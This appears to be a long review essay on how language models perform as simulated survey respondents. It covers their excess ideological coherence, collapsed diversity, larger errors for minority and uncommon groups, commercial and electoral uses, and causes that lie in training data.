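Many of the human Democrats are to the right of many of the human Republicans, but the simulated parties barely overlap, so a simulated person's party is almost enough to predict their answer. The real figures must have been roughly like this. Party can't explain more than 100% of the variance in the simulated answers, so a ratio of 7.56 means that it explained at most 13% of the variance in the human answers.

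Bang and colleagues conclude that the simulated public answers "like a population of ideologues". The models give nearly every simulated person the kind of belief system that Converse found in a small minority of real people.

Survey noise partly explains why people look less coherent than simulated respondents, but its effect is too small to account for the whole difference. People misread questions or answer carelessly, which weakens the correlations between their answers. GPT-6.1-Sol's answers were 1.38 times as repeatable as people's. If all questions are equally reliable, an observed correlation is the underlying one multiplied by the reliability. More repeatable answers would therefore raise GPT-6.1-Sol's correlations by a factor of about 1.4, but the actual factor was 4.65.

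Noise in Qwen's answers, by contrast, makes its simulated groups look more like human ones than they are. After an adjustment that matched its totals to the human ones, its answers to a repeated question were only about half to two thirds as reliable as people's. Part of its nearly human spread within parties therefore comes from the same persona answering differently on different draws, and the lasting differences between members of a party are smaller than 0.91 suggests. The random answers also weaken its correlations, so its excess constraint would look greater without them.

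The largest model, GPT-6.1-Sol, did worst on every measure, but I would not read much into that ranking because it answered all 14 questions for a persona in one go, while the other two models answered each question separately. Having its earlier answers in context may have made it more consistent. Gemma and Qwen are a fairer comparison and are similar in size, yet Gemma showed much more constraint than Qwen on every survey.

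Telling the models that real people often hold mixed views lowered the correlations between unrelated issues by only about 15% at most, and it made the spread within parties even smaller. When Bang and colleagues adjusted each question's answers in the op-ed study to match the human totals, unrelated issues were still 1.54 times as correlated in Qwen's answers as in people's, and 2.43 times as correlated in Gemma's. Their remedy is to give each persona lasting differences from its party's line.

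### Outside American politics

All three surveys cover American politics, where party is the main dividing line. Excess coherence also appears elsewhere, but the differences between groups may not be exaggerated there.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, gave 37 models the profiles of real Lithuanian employees and had them answer a 68-question survey about work performance, engagement and attitudes to change. The models used less of the answer scale than the employees did, with a standard deviation of 0.79 across a simulated respondent's answers, compared with 1.19 for a real employee's. The models also produced connections that were absent from the employees' answers. On four of seven chains in which one attitude might influence another through a third, the simulated data showed a significant effect that the human data did not.

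Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė scored each sample on how well it reproduced the structure of the human data. The best language model scored 0.81. A Gaussian copula, a statistical method that copies the distribution of each answer and the correlations between answers, scored 0.82 when fitted to other employees' data. The real answers of the people being simulated scored 0.89.

The group differences, however, were about right. Switching a persona between manager and non-manager changed its answers by 0.49 human standard deviations, compared with a real difference of 0.46. Changing its education changed them by 0.33, compared with 0.44 in people. So the models made individuals too coherent but did not exaggerate the differences between groups, at least on these two attributes. Party may be an unusually strong cue in an American political survey.

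Models also erase much of the disagreement among professional philosophers, whose worked-out belief systems might have made them easier to simulate accurately. Shi and Haupt (2026) found this in *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, a comparison based on 277 philosophers and seven models. Part of the reason is that the models treat specialists in a field as if they held very similar views.

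High average agreement with human answers can hide these problems. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) compared answers from four families of open models with human answers to the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. Even where average agreement was high, the relationships between answers to different questions could differ from those in the human data.

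### The shape of a simulated population

*The Chameleon's Limit* analyzes the whole questionnaire at once, whereas correlations compare two questions at a time. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues gave eight models 1,144 personas, each with 26 attributes ranging from age and income to hobbies and criminal record. The models answered a 44-question personality test as each persona, and each set of answers can be plotted as a point in 44 dimensions. These points form one cloud, and the answers of 2,058 Americans to the same test form another. The researchers compared the two clouds in three ways.

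Coverage is the share of the human cloud that the simulated one reaches. Draw a sphere around each real person that extends to that person's k-th nearest fellow human. Then

coverage = spheres that contain at least one simulated point ÷ all spheres

Uniformity shows whether the points are spread out or bunched up. Drop random probes into the region that the simulated points occupy, and let u be the distance from a probe to the nearest simulated point. Then pick the same number of simulated points at random and let w be the distance from each to its nearest neighbour. The Hopkins statistic is

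H = Σu ÷ (Σu + Σw)

If the points are scattered at random, the two kinds of distance are similar and H is about 0.5. If the points form tight clusters, most probes land far from any point, while neighbouring points are close together. For example, if the average distance is 3 from a probe to its nearest point and 1 between neighbouring points, H is 0.75. If the points are evenly spaced, as on a grid, H moves towards 0.

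Complexity is the number of independent directions in which neighbouring points differ. On a line, doubling the distance from a point roughly doubles the number of neighbours. On a flat surface it quadruples them, and each further dimension doubles the number again. The estimate for one point uses the distances r₁, r₂, … to its k nearest neighbours:

complexity = (k − 1) ÷ [ln(r_k ÷ r₁) + ln(r_k ÷ r₂) + … + ln(r_k ÷ r_(k−1))]

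The three measures need to be used together because each is easy to satisfy on its own. For example, a long curve could score well on coverage by passing close to most of the human points, even though it has only one dimension.

The last two columns of the table show how closely the personas followed the personality in their prompts.

| | Coverage | H | Complexity | Fidelity (ρ) | Polarization (d) |
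|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.00 | 0.57 | 14.4 | – | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.47 | 0.69 | 5.3 | .92 | 7.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.80 | 0.71 | 7.3 | .81 | 4.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.44 | 0.68 | 5.8 | .92 | 7.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 0.70 | 5.1 | .94 | 13.7 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B | 0.16 | 0.91 | 4.6 | .80 | 4.1 |
| CoSER-Qwen-32B | 0.56 | 0.72 | 4.6 | .92 | 9.6 |
| HER-32B | 0.38 | 0.65 | 6.8 | .93 | 11.0 |
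| MiniMax-M2-Her | 0.06 | 0.50 | 22.3 | .41 | 1.1 |

Seven of the eight models produced populations that were more clustered than human ones and at most half as complex. Each persona's attributes include a low, neutral or high level on each of the five traits that the test measures, and the answers from most models vary in roughly five to seven dimensions. We'd expect this if the models mostly translated those five levels into answers and ignored nearly everything else about the person.

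A high complexity score can be misleading. MiniMax-M2-Her scored higher than people on complexity, but its answers were almost entirely outside the human region. Much of its variety was noise, since three self-introductions it wrote for the same persona differed nearly as much as introductions for different personas.

The human coverage of 1.00 isn't a realistic target, because it comes from comparing the sample with itself. A fresh sample of people would score somewhat lower. The random personas also weren't matched to the 2,058 Americans, so some of the distance could come from differences in who was being simulated. That can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3-32B's answers still broke up into separate clusters when it was given those same people's profiles.

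### Why faithful personas made polarized populations

Fidelity in the table is a rank correlation between the trait level in the prompt and the persona's score on that trait. Polarization is Cohen's d, the difference between the average scores of the "high" and "low" personas divided by the spread within each group. Every model with a fidelity above 0.9 had a d above 6.

A rank correlation rewards a model for scoring the high personas above the low ones. It doesn't penalize the model for pushing them too far apart, or for giving everyone at the same level the same score. The safest way to get the order right is to score one group at the top of the scale and the other at the bottom. Qwen3-32B's average d was 13.7. On a five-point scale, two groups can be at most four points apart, so a d that large requires a spread within each group of less than 0.3 points. The model flattened differences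 among people with the same personality level, just as models flattened differences among members of the same party.

Xiao and colleagues compare these values with human studies, where group differences in personality are usually between 0.1 and 0.5 and a d of 2 counts as huge. This comparison makes the models look worse than they are, because the human studies compare groups such as men and women, whereas the personas were sorted by the trait itself. If we split people into thirds by their scores on a normally distributed trait, the top and bottom thirds differ by a d of about 4. The top and bottom tenths differ by about 8.5. By that standard, Qwen3-4B's 4.2 is unremarkable, and whether Llama's 7.8 is too high depends on how extreme a "high" level is meant to be. HER-32B and Qwen3-32B, at 11.0 and 13.7, are still too polarized.

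Xiao and colleagues also increased the number of personas from 50 to 1,100, but coverage and complexity hardly improved. If a model uses only a few of the 26 attributes, a new persona that differs from an existing one only in the others will get much the same answers and fall into the same cluster. This would also explain why larger samples stopped improving the match to the population in the earlier test of eleven models.

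Extra training on playing characters mostly narrowed the simulated population further. CoSER-Llama-8B, a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on characters from literature, had a coverage of 0.16, compared with 0.47 for the original. Among the Qwen models, coverage fell from 0.64 to 0.56 after similar training. It was 0.38 in HER-32B, which had also been through reinforcement learning, although complexity rose. This is likely because such training rewards the model for playing each character convincingly but not for making a large group of characters as varied as real people.

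Still, CoSER-Llama-8B may be a special case. It chose the neutral answer 83.7% of the time and never used two of the five options. It seems more likely that the model has become bad at questionnaires than that it represents human personality narrowly, since it gave the widest range of answers of all eight models on a set of moral dilemmas.

### Why party dominates one study and not the other

The results on those moral dilemmas seem to contradict the political survey results. Bang and colleagues found that party explained several times too much of the variance. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, political ideology explained at most 0.5% of the variance in any model's moral judgements. That is close to what chance would produce, since randomly dividing the 1,144 personas into four groups, one for each possible ideology, would explain about 0.26%.

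The simplest explanation is that the surveys covered issues the parties fight over, such as taxes and climate, while the 131 dilemmas were personal disputes in which the model had to decide whether the narrator or the other people were in the wrong. It's not obvious what a conservative should think about a quarrel between flatmates. The prompt also included an instruction to judge as an impartial observer, which gives the model a reason to set the persona's outlook aside. In one example from Qwen3-32B, the most liberal and the most conservative personas both clustered on the neutral answer.

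We don't know how far this departs from real people, because Xiao and colleagues had no human answers to the dilemmas. The two results are also on different scales, since the ratio of 7.56 compares the model with people, while 0.5% is a share of the model's own variance. That 0.5% would be five times too high if ideology explained 0.1% of the variance in human judgements, but too low if it explained 5%.

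The personas also differed. Those in the surveys had only six attributes, including party and ideology, which usually matched because the profiles came from real people. The longer personas had one political attribute among 26, and the researchers had combined the attributes at random, so a persona's politics did little to predict the rest of its profile. A single political attribute is also easier to overlook in such a long list. When the models wrote self-introductions from these personas, they stated the gender in 89% of them and the country in 86%, but politics in only 57% and social class in 23%. The researchers detected these mentions by keyword, so they would have missed an introduction that hinted at class by describing a job.

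Both results are consistent with a model that picks out the attributes most obviously relevant to the question and gives similar answers to everyone who shares them. On a tax question that attribute is party, and on a personality test it is the trait level. A quarrel between strangers may have no such attribute, so a liberal and a conservative can get the same answer. Flattening would then be a constant problem that takes different forms on different questionnaires, and a simulation that treats the parties fairly on one topic could still stereotype them on another.

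Nobody has separated the effect of the questions from the effect of persona length. Doing so would require giving the same models short and long personas of the same people, asking both the political questions and the dilemmas, and comparing the answers with the people's own. No model appears in both studies, and none of the models given the dilemmas was a general-purpose frontier system like GPT-6.1-Sol.

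## Which groups are misrepresented and who is harmed

Language models misrepresent some groups more than others. Studies' findings are mostly consistent on this, but they differ on which groups fare worst and on whether models exaggerate or shrink the differences between groups.

### Whose opinions a model gives by default

In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues compared the answers of nine models with those of the 60 American demographic groups in OpinionQA. The gap was about as wide as the one between Democrats and Republicans on climate change. Some models trained on human feedback leaned left. The models reflected the opinions of several groups poorly, including people aged 65 and over and widowed people. Telling the models to answer as members of a group did not remove the mismatch. All nine models are now obsolete, but *Speak vs. Know* (2026) cites later studies which found that personas,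 or examples of a group's answers, can narrow such gaps but not close them.

In *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of adding a persona. They asked two open models, Llama-2-13B and Qwen3-4B, 31 questions from the US part of the World Values Survey, with and without a persona. The personas came from real respondents and listed up to eight attributes, including education, income, religion and ethnicity.

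Overall, the personas made almost no difference to how often the models gave the same answer as the real respondent. Llama matched 37.0% of the time without a persona and 36.6% with one, while Qwen matched 39.1% without and 39.8% with. Random guessing would have matched 27.3% of the time.

| Group | Respondents (about) | Llama, no persona | Llama, persona | Qwen, no persona | Qwen, persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
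| Black | 206 | 33.7% | 33.9% | 35.2% | 36.8% |
| Hispanic | 447 | 35.5% | 35.7% | 37.1% | 38.1% |
| White | 1,500 | 38.0% | 37.3% | 40.3% | 40.7% |
| Low income | 507 | 34.7% | 36.6% | 36.9% | 38.5% |
| High income | 199 | 37.1% | 37.3% | 40.0% | 40.5% |
| Lower education | 45 | 32.9% | 36.2% | 33.7% | 36.1% |
| Higher education | 1,150 | 38.4% | 37.5% | 41.3% | 41.3% |

Without a persona, a model has no information about the respondent and gives practically the same answers to everyone. Those default answers matched white respondents more often than Black ones, and educated respondents more often than less educated ones. This could be because the default answers are closer to what white and educated Americans think, or because those groups agree more among themselves, which would make any single answer fit more of them. The table is not enough to tell these explanations apart.

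Taday Morocho and colleagues warn that personas can redistribute error in ways that hurt subgroups. But among the larger groups, personas if anything helped those the models had predicted less accurately. The gap between the highest and lowest education levels fell from 7.6 points to 5.2 for Qwen and from 5.5 to 1.3 for Llama, partly because Llama got worse at predicting educated people. None of the changes in the table was statistically significant on the researchers' test, so the safest reading is that personas left the disparities roughly unchanged.

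The warning applies better to the smallest groups. Llama's accuracy for people who had never had a job fell from 39.2% to 30.6%. Some of these changes are mostly noise, however. Qwen's accuracy for farm owners rose by 5.9 points, but there were only four farm owners, so the improvement is about seven answers.

The effect of adding a persona also varied by question, with little change on most and a large change on a few. On confidence in the United Nations, both models matched more people's answers exactly. Qwen's answers also got closer to people's on average, but Llama's didn't, because its remaining errors were as large as before or larger. Counting only exact matches would have shown an improvement in both models. Neither model is close to the current frontier, and the researchers drew only one answer per person and question, so the exact figures wouldn't apply to a system in use today.

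### The groups with the largest errors

In Pew's report of 30 September 2026, Smith and five colleagues tested whether digital twins built with recent systems could duplicate the results of high-quality polls. They gave the twins profile information about people and compared the twins' answers with the poll results. The twins estimated the public mood poorly and were especially error-prone for Republicans and Black adults. The exaggerated subgroup differences and near-universal answers described earlier come from the report's chapter on replicating public opinion. In a separate question-and-answer page, Pew also draws on other studies to say that AI estimates represent Republican views less well than Democratic ones and understate disagreement.

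A general lean to the left would explain large errors for Republicans but not, on its own, for Black adults, since most Black Americans who vote choose Democrats. Stereotyping could explain the errors for both groups. A model that treats a group's typical view as the view of all its members will exaggerate how strongly Black adults reject a Republican politician.

In 2025, Verasight compared 1,500 real survey responses with 1,500 simulated ones from each of several OpenAI models. GPT-4o-mini performed best, and the newer o3 and GPT-5 did worse. According to FlowingData, a blog about statistics, the average error was around 8 percentage points for the main demographic subgroups and as much as 15 for Black respondents' disapproval of Trump. The magazine Futurism reports that the model overstated their disapproval.

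Errors in Verasight's smallest groups reached 30 points, but part of any such error comes from the survey rather than the model. A group that makes up 2% of a 1,500-person sample has 30 members. If half of the group's population holds some view, the survey's estimate will be off by about 7 points on average through chance alone. A representative sample of that size would include around 180 Black respondents, and chance would typically account for about 3 points of the 15-point error for this group.

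Kennedy, Shor and Austin (2026) found that simulation performs substantially worse for less common groups, such as Black Republicans. These are the groups for which it is supposed to be most useful, because real respondents are hard to find. Black Republicans' race and party suggest different answers. A national poll may also contain only a handful of them, so a researcher would have little human data with which to catch the error.

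*When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, December 2026) makes the widest comparison of groups. It divides people by sex, age, education, race or ethnicity, income and employment, and covers seven topics: health, employment, crime, politics, technology use, education and values. Across all the questions, the models were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. The pattern found in small open models therefore also appears in leading ones, and in Canadian as well as American surveys.

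As mentioned earlier, Ratto found that the survey's overall average beat the models' answers for specific groups. This sounds as if the models know nothing about how groups differ, but it doesn't follow from that result alone. Take two groups of equal size, one *d* points above the survey average and the other *d* points below. Suppose a simulation is off by *b* points for both groups and multiplies their distance from the average by *k*. Then

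mean squared error of the simulation = b² + (k − 1)²d²

mean squared error of using the average = d²

With no shared error (b = 0), the simulation is less accurate than the average only if it more than doubles the real difference or reverses it. But even a simulation that gets the difference exactly right (k = 1) is less accurate than the average when b is larger than d. If the real figures are 55% and 45% and the simulated ones are 62% and 52%, the simulation is seven points off for each group, while the average of 50% is five points off. Most demographic groups differ modestly on most questions, so a moderate shared error is enough to make the simulation less accurate than the average.

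The average also has an unfair advantage, because it can be calculated only after running the survey. The result is more damaging because Ratto also found that the models rarely reproduced which groups differed most. *Population Fidelity* (2026) found a similar combination. Ignoring demographics and predicting the centre of the survey for everyone matched or beat the models in 157 of 164 tests. In 30 cases, the correlation between the simulated and real patterns of difference was zero or slightly below, which means the models had missed the pattern rather than reversed it.

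### Why differences shrink on some questions and grow on others

Ratto found that models compressed the differences between groups on some topics and exaggerated them on others. On specific questions, they erased differences in access to services and other parts of lived experience, but exaggerated differences by education, sex and race or ethnicity. Models could produce both errors by giving every member of a group the group's most common answer.

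| Question | Group A, real | Group B, real | Real gap | Simulated A | Simulated B | Simulated gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do you have a regular doctor? | 85% yes | 65% yes | 20 points | 100% yes | 100% yes | 0 |
| Should the government raise this tax? | 55% yes | 45% yes | 10 points | 100% yes | 0% yes | 100 points |

If a model always gave each group's majority answer, the difference in who has a doctor would disappear, because most people in both groups have one. The small difference over the tax would become total opposition, because the majorities disagree. Real models are rarely this extreme, but a weaker tendency to give the majority answer distorts differences in the same ways. It also produces the near-universal answers that Pew found.

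Giving every simulated person the most common answer can misrepresent disadvantaged groups the most. Suppose 85% of group A and 65% of group B have a doctor. A simulation in which everyone has a doctor is off by 15 points for group A and 35 points for group B. On questions about access, the group with less access is usually further from the common answer, so its error is larger even if the model has no particular bias against it.

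Ratto also found that models sometimes misrepresented the same group in different ways on the same question. This can happen when a group is almost evenly split, because two models with slightly different estimates can fall on opposite sides of 50% and give opposite answers.

A second likely cause is that training text links a label to opinions on some topics more than others. People often argue about taxes and policing in terms of class and race, so a model has plenty of text from which to learn those links. Text that links being poor to waiting three weeks for an appointment is surely rarer, and much of it doesn't mention the writer's income. On questions about such experiences, the label may barely change the model's default answer. Ratto's results are consistent with both causes and don't show how much each contributes.

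Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* tested a system of digital twins called THESEUS, which was off by 6.6 points for the whole sample, 13.8 for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents. Verasight concludes that the model pulls every group towards an even split. That would shrink the difference between the parties on the kind of question where other models exaggerate it. A system that gives hedged answers, or chooses between answers too randomly, could produce this pull. But a pull towards 50% should cause little error for a group that is already near it, so the large error for independents suggests that something else also went wrong.

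### Outsiders' portrayals

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Replace Human Participants*, examine whose perspective a model takes when it speaks for a group, whereas surveys compare the group's numerical responses. The full version, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, reports studies with 3,200 people, covering 16 demographic identities and four models.

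The central comparison used two sets of human answers, one from members of a group answering as themselves and one from people outside the group answering as they imagined a member would. The researchers checked which set a model's answers resembled more when it was given a persona from that group. For a number of identities, the model's answers were closer to the outsiders' answers. A blind person giving an opinion on immigration may not mention blindness, whereas a sighted person pretending to be blind probably would.

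Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson trace the misportrayal of groups to the fact that training text seldom records who wrote it. A model learns what to associate with the word "blind" partly from sighted people writing about blindness, so it may answer as sighted people imagine a blind person would. They also found that models flatten groups, giving less varied answers than the groups' members do. Their third objection is that a prompt which presents an identity as the reason for a person's answers treats that identity as a fixed essence.

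A model can misportray a group and still match its survey answers. For example, a simulated blind respondent might choose the right answer but explain it in a way no blind person would, so good survey scores don't show whether a simulation is fit for user testing or focus groups, where the client wants to hear people's reasons in their own words. A simulation might also give realistic explanations but the wrong survey answers.

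Historically, others have often spoken for marginalized groups, discounted what members knew from their own lives, and described the groups as if everyone in them were alike. The paper argues that a model that does the same repeats this wrong. Philosophers call the general problem epistemic injustice. Khan, Sivakumar and colleagues apply the term in *Quantifying Risk of Epistemic Harm from the Use of AI Surrogates* to models that systematically misrepresent certain groups in their role as sources of knowledge.

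If the historical argument is right, two errors of the same size can do different amounts of harm. A ten-point error about Black adults would be worse than a ten-point error about Republicans, even if nobody acted on either. Anyone who thinks harm consists only of worse outcomes will reject this, because on that view an error that changes no decision is harmless. The argument also can't explain why flattening affects dominant groups as well, but this doesn't contradict the claim that flattening harms marginalized groups more.

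Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson take a narrower position than the workshop title suggests. They object to replacing people whose identity matters to the task, but accept that the benefits may outweigh the harms where taking part could hurt participants, or where simulated answers only supplement human ones.

### Markets, campaigns and public policy

StatSocial already sells digital twins for market research tasks such as testing advertisements and validating products. In its *Digital Twins Validation Benchmark Study 2*, the company says the twins are based on more than 150 million US adults. It puts their average error at 3.3 points, compared with 1 to 3 for panels recruited by random sampling and 5 to 6 for online panels that anyone can join. It also promises results in under two hours rather than days or months.

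Those are a seller's figures, but even if they are correct, the average error for a whole population can be small when the errors for subgroups are large. Suppose Democrats and Republicans are equally numerous, and 90% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans support a policy. If the simulated figures are 76% and 22%, the errors are 14 and 12 points, yet overall support is 49% instead of 50%. Errors like these might not matter to a company that only wants to know how many people will buy a product, but they would badly mislead one that wants to know which people will buy it.

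StatSocial also says that its twins include audiences traditional research can't reach. This claim conflicts most directly with the findings of Kennedy and colleagues, who found the worst performance in uncommon groups. It is also the hardest to check, because checking it requires reaching those people.

Simple statistical methods can also match or beat language models at predicting individual answers. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) compared four models with a lookup that predicts each person's answer from their demographics. On the General Social Survey, the lookup was right 58.9% of the time, the best model tied with it, and Llama-8B was right 49.6% of the time. A logistic regression reached 62.2%. On the World Values Survey, when the models had to give a single answer, all of them scored 13.9 to 21.8 points below the lookup. These statistical methods need human data, but a company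 that already has such data may not gain anything from a simulation, at least for predicting individual answers.

Election campaigns are likely to use simulated data because they depend on knowing how particular groups will react. Futurism describes a plausible but hypothetical case in which a presidential campaign uses such data to write its message to Black voters. If the data had the 15-point error found in Verasight's test, the campaign would think these voters were more uniformly opposed to Trump than they were. A Democratic campaign might then neglect voters it could still lose, and a Republican campaign might not seek votes it could win.

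Several researchers have proposed using language models in notice and comment, the US process in which a federal agency publishes a proposed rule, anyone may respond, and the agency has to answer the significant comments. *DOCKET* (2026) tested whether models could reflect what different groups raise in these comments, and they couldn't. Real commenters concentrated on a few provisions of a rule, while the models spread their points almost evenly across all the provisions. Giving the models a persona from a particular group did very little to change this.

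The models agreed most with government and industry. *DOCKET* suggests this is partly because the process uses formal language, as those groups do. It also suggests that personas may work better in surveys because the training text contains more realistic survey answers from groups. Comments are therefore a harder test than multiple-choice questions. Survey questions are chosen in advance, whereas the main value of a public comment may be that it raises something the agency hadn't considered.

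### Synthetic polls in the 2026 midterms

Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compares synthetic and real polls with the November 2026 results in 14 Senate races. Because voters determined the correct answers, no survey firm could design the test in its own favour. The synthetic polls missed the margin between the two parties by 8.3 points, and averages of real polls taken the same day missed it by 6.4. Both figures are root mean square errors, which give large misses extra weight. An error of 8.3 points in the margin is about 4 points in each candidate's share of the two-party vote.

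The real polls were slightly more accurate, but fourteen races are too few to be confident in a difference of 1.9 points, especially as the errors in those races weren't independent. *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026* (Keeter, 2026) found that polls had the direction of the election right but generally understated the Democrats' advantage. A table of separate races includes a shared error like that several times.

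The result also has little bearing on subgroups. Vote choice in a well-covered race is about as easy to simulate as any subject. THESEUS came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of Trump and within 1.8 on which party people wanted in Congress, but Verasight found errors of up to 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Simulating ten times as many people reduced the typical error only from 6.8 points to 6.7.

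Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has a commercial reason to publish tests that synthetic polls fail. It also chooses the questions, prompts and systems, all of which can affect the result. Its numbers are still worth considering, and an election result is hard to distort, but the party-level errors it reports deserve more caution than those from a disinterested laboratory.

Pew also has a stake, although it doesn't sell polls in the same way. Deane (2026), in *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work*, says that real people answer Pew's surveys and that Pew doesn't create or model synthetic public opinion. Dimock (2026), in *The 2026 Midterms Will Be Uniquely Difficult for Polls*, lists synthetic surveys among the year's problems for pollsters. Ratto, Taday Morocho and Kennedy and their colleagues also found uneven subgroup errors, so that conclusion doesn't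 depend on Pew or Verasight, though the conclusion about the midterms rests largely on Verasight.

### The case for simulated respondents

Defenders of the method can point to successes. An article from QUT, an Australian university, describes a *Nature* study in which Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 American experiments with almost 120,000 participants. They gave GPT-4 descriptions of hypothetical respondents along with the experimental messages and questions. The model's predictions correlated strongly with the real results.

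This is compatible with poor subgroup polling. An experiment measures the difference between people who saw a message and people who didn't. If a simulation overstates support by seven points in both conditions, the error cancels and the estimated effect is correct. A poll has no second condition to subtract, so its estimate is seven points too high. Comparing two subgroups would also cancel a shared error, but Ratto's results suggest that much of the error isn't shared.

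Jacy Anthis and colleagues make the most careful defence of simulations in a 2025 position paper, *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*. They argue that simulations can already be used in pilot and exploratory studies, not that they can replace human participants. They name five obstacles to wider use and consider all of them tractable. Two of these are failures described here, a lack of diversity in the answers and bias for or against particular groups. A 2025 article from Stanford suggests uses such as testing assumptions cheaply and estimating how large a human sample needs to be. A mistake at that stage usually wastes some of a researcher's time, because the final results still come from human participants.

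Simulated pilot studies can still harm subgroups. Suppose a pilot shows no difference between rich and poor respondents in access to a service. The researcher may then recruit too few poor people to detect a real difference, or drop the question. If the question is dropped, the human study that follows can't correct the pilot's error.

The value of a simulation also depends on the alternatives. Real surveys have problems too, such as Pew's cumulative response rate of 3%, and a small charity may have no money for a survey at all. For some sensitive subjects, Khan and colleagues note, avoiding human participants has ethical as well as practical benefits. In such cases a rough simulation could be better than a guess, provided that whoever uses it knows how rough it is for the group in question, though the evidence on uncommon groups suggests that this condition is hard to meet.

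### Documented and feared harms

A simulation leaves a group worse off only if it is wrong about the group, somebody relies on it instead of asking people, and the error changes a decision to the group's disadvantage. The first step is well documented. There is also evidence for the second, since companies sell and use simulated respondents, and the Pew Research Center describes firms that ask AI what the public thinks instead of asking people. No published case seems to trace one of these errors to a worse outcome for a group.

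An (2026), in the ZDNet Korea column *Do Large LLMs Amplify Inequality?*, objects to skipping these steps. Responding to publicity for a South Korean research project on how language models "erase minorities and amplify inequality", An distinguishes under-reproducing a group in persona surveys from inequality in the real world. That is a fair objection to the claim that models amplify inequality. It is a weaker objection to the claim that they erase minorities, or to the argument that misportrayal is a wrong in itself.

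The lack of a documented case is weak evidence that no harm has occurred. Companies rarely publish the research behind a product, and a group that nobody surveyed can't easily learn that a model answered in its place. The errors also tend to look reasonable. If simulated low-income patients report the same access to doctors as everyone else, the health department's figures won't show a real shortage, and the department will have no reason to survey the patients themselves.

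## Causes in training data and post-training

A chat model is trained in two stages, and either could give it a stereotyped picture of a group. The first stage produces a base model, which learns to predict text, and the second, post-training, turns the base model into an assistant. The best evidence about causes comes from interventions, in which researchers change the training or the model and observe how the answers change. Weaker evidence shows only a correlation between the training data and the answers, and several popular explanations are still conjecture.

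### How a label becomes a stereotype

Suppose that, in a base model's training data, nine in ten passages that mention a liberal and discuss the size of the military argue for cuts. The model will predict this text best if, after the word "liberal", it rates an argument for cuts nine times as likely as an argument for growth, regardless of how real liberals are divided.

Text whose writers identify themselves as members of a group can easily be more one-sided than the group itself. Suppose 60% of liberals want a smaller military, 40% want a larger one, and both sides write about it equally often. If those who want a smaller one are six times as likely to mention that they are liberal when they write about it, the passages that mention it will favor a smaller military by 9 to 1 (0.6 × 6 to 0.4 × 1).

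Liberals who argue for a larger military are rare in such text, so the model has few examples to learn from. It has to combine what it learned about liberals with what it learned about people who want a larger military. A toy model shows how this can go wrong. Give the stated stance and the label a weight each, and multiply:

odds of expressing the stated stance = weight of the stance × weight of the label

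In this invented example, a stated stance favours itself 20 to 1, and the label weighs 9 to 1 for or against it.

| What the persona contains | Odds | Chance of expressing the stance |
|---|---|---|
| Stance only | 20 to 1 | 95% |
| Stance and matching label (congruous) | 20 × 9 = 180 to 1 | 99% |
| Stance and conflicting label (incongruous) | 20 ÷ 9 = 2.2 to 1 | 69% |
| Label only | 9 to 1 for the group's typical stance | 90% |

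The label has the same weight in both directions, but a matching label adds only 4 points while a conflicting one subtracts 26. Liu and colleagues' political scores were lopsided in the same way, so their result doesn't require a special mechanism for conflicting personas. The fit is only rough. A label weight of about 3.5 to 1 would reproduce their average scores with no label (91.6) and with a conflicting one (75.9), but the score with a matching label would then be about 97, and it was actually 92.5. Some statements probably fail for reasons unrelated to the label, such as vague wording.

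The toy model illustrates Liu and colleagues' hypothesis that models overgeneralize from the demographic description. Their experiment changed the label in the prompt, so it is good evidence that labels lower the scores. Showing where this effect comes from would require changing the training text, which they didn't do.

A sensible reader would use a label to guess a person's view only until the person states it. Once the prompt says that this liberal wants a larger military, the number of other liberals who agree no longer matters, so there is no reason to multiply the weights. A model that follows instructions more strictly gives the stated stance more weight, and at 1,000 to 1 even the incongruous persona expresses its stance 99% of the time. But the last row of the table stays at 90%, because there is no stated stance to outweigh the label. Better instruction-following could therefore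 stop models from ignoring stated views while leaving groups as flattened as before.

Multiplying odds also gives the wrong result when attributes overlap. If "Republican" and "conservative" each favor an answer by 4 to 1, the product is 16 to 1, which is too high because the second label mostly repeats the first. A model that combined them this way would exaggerate party differences whenever a persona listed both, as the personas in the three political surveys did. I am guessing that language models combine attributes this way, and I know of no direct test.

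### What the training text contains

Most companies don't publish their training data. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) sampled the public training data of Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. Its classifier labelled 3.8% of the documents in Olmo 3's main pre-training set as left-leaning and 2.2% as right-leaning. Left-leaning documents were 1.7 to 2.6 times as common as right-leaning ones in the pre-training sets, and 6.3 times as common in Olmo 3's supervised fine-tuning data.

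They then compared the documents' stances on eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare, with the models' stances. To measure the models' stances, they gave each model 239 statements from European voting-advice tools in 72 wordings, 30 times per wording. The correlation between the documents' and models' stances averaged 0.88, and it was already 0.92 for Olmo 3's base model, before post-training.

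The 0.88 correlation is weaker evidence than it looks because it rests on only eight issues and the pre-training sets took very similar positions on them, with an average correlation of 0.96. A model's stances would probably match text it was never trained on almost as well. Ceron and colleagues state that they have not shown a cause. They also gave the models no persona, so their result is about why models lean left by default. That lean may contribute to the larger errors for Republicans, but it can't explain why a model given a conservative persona with a liberal view would revert to a conservative view.

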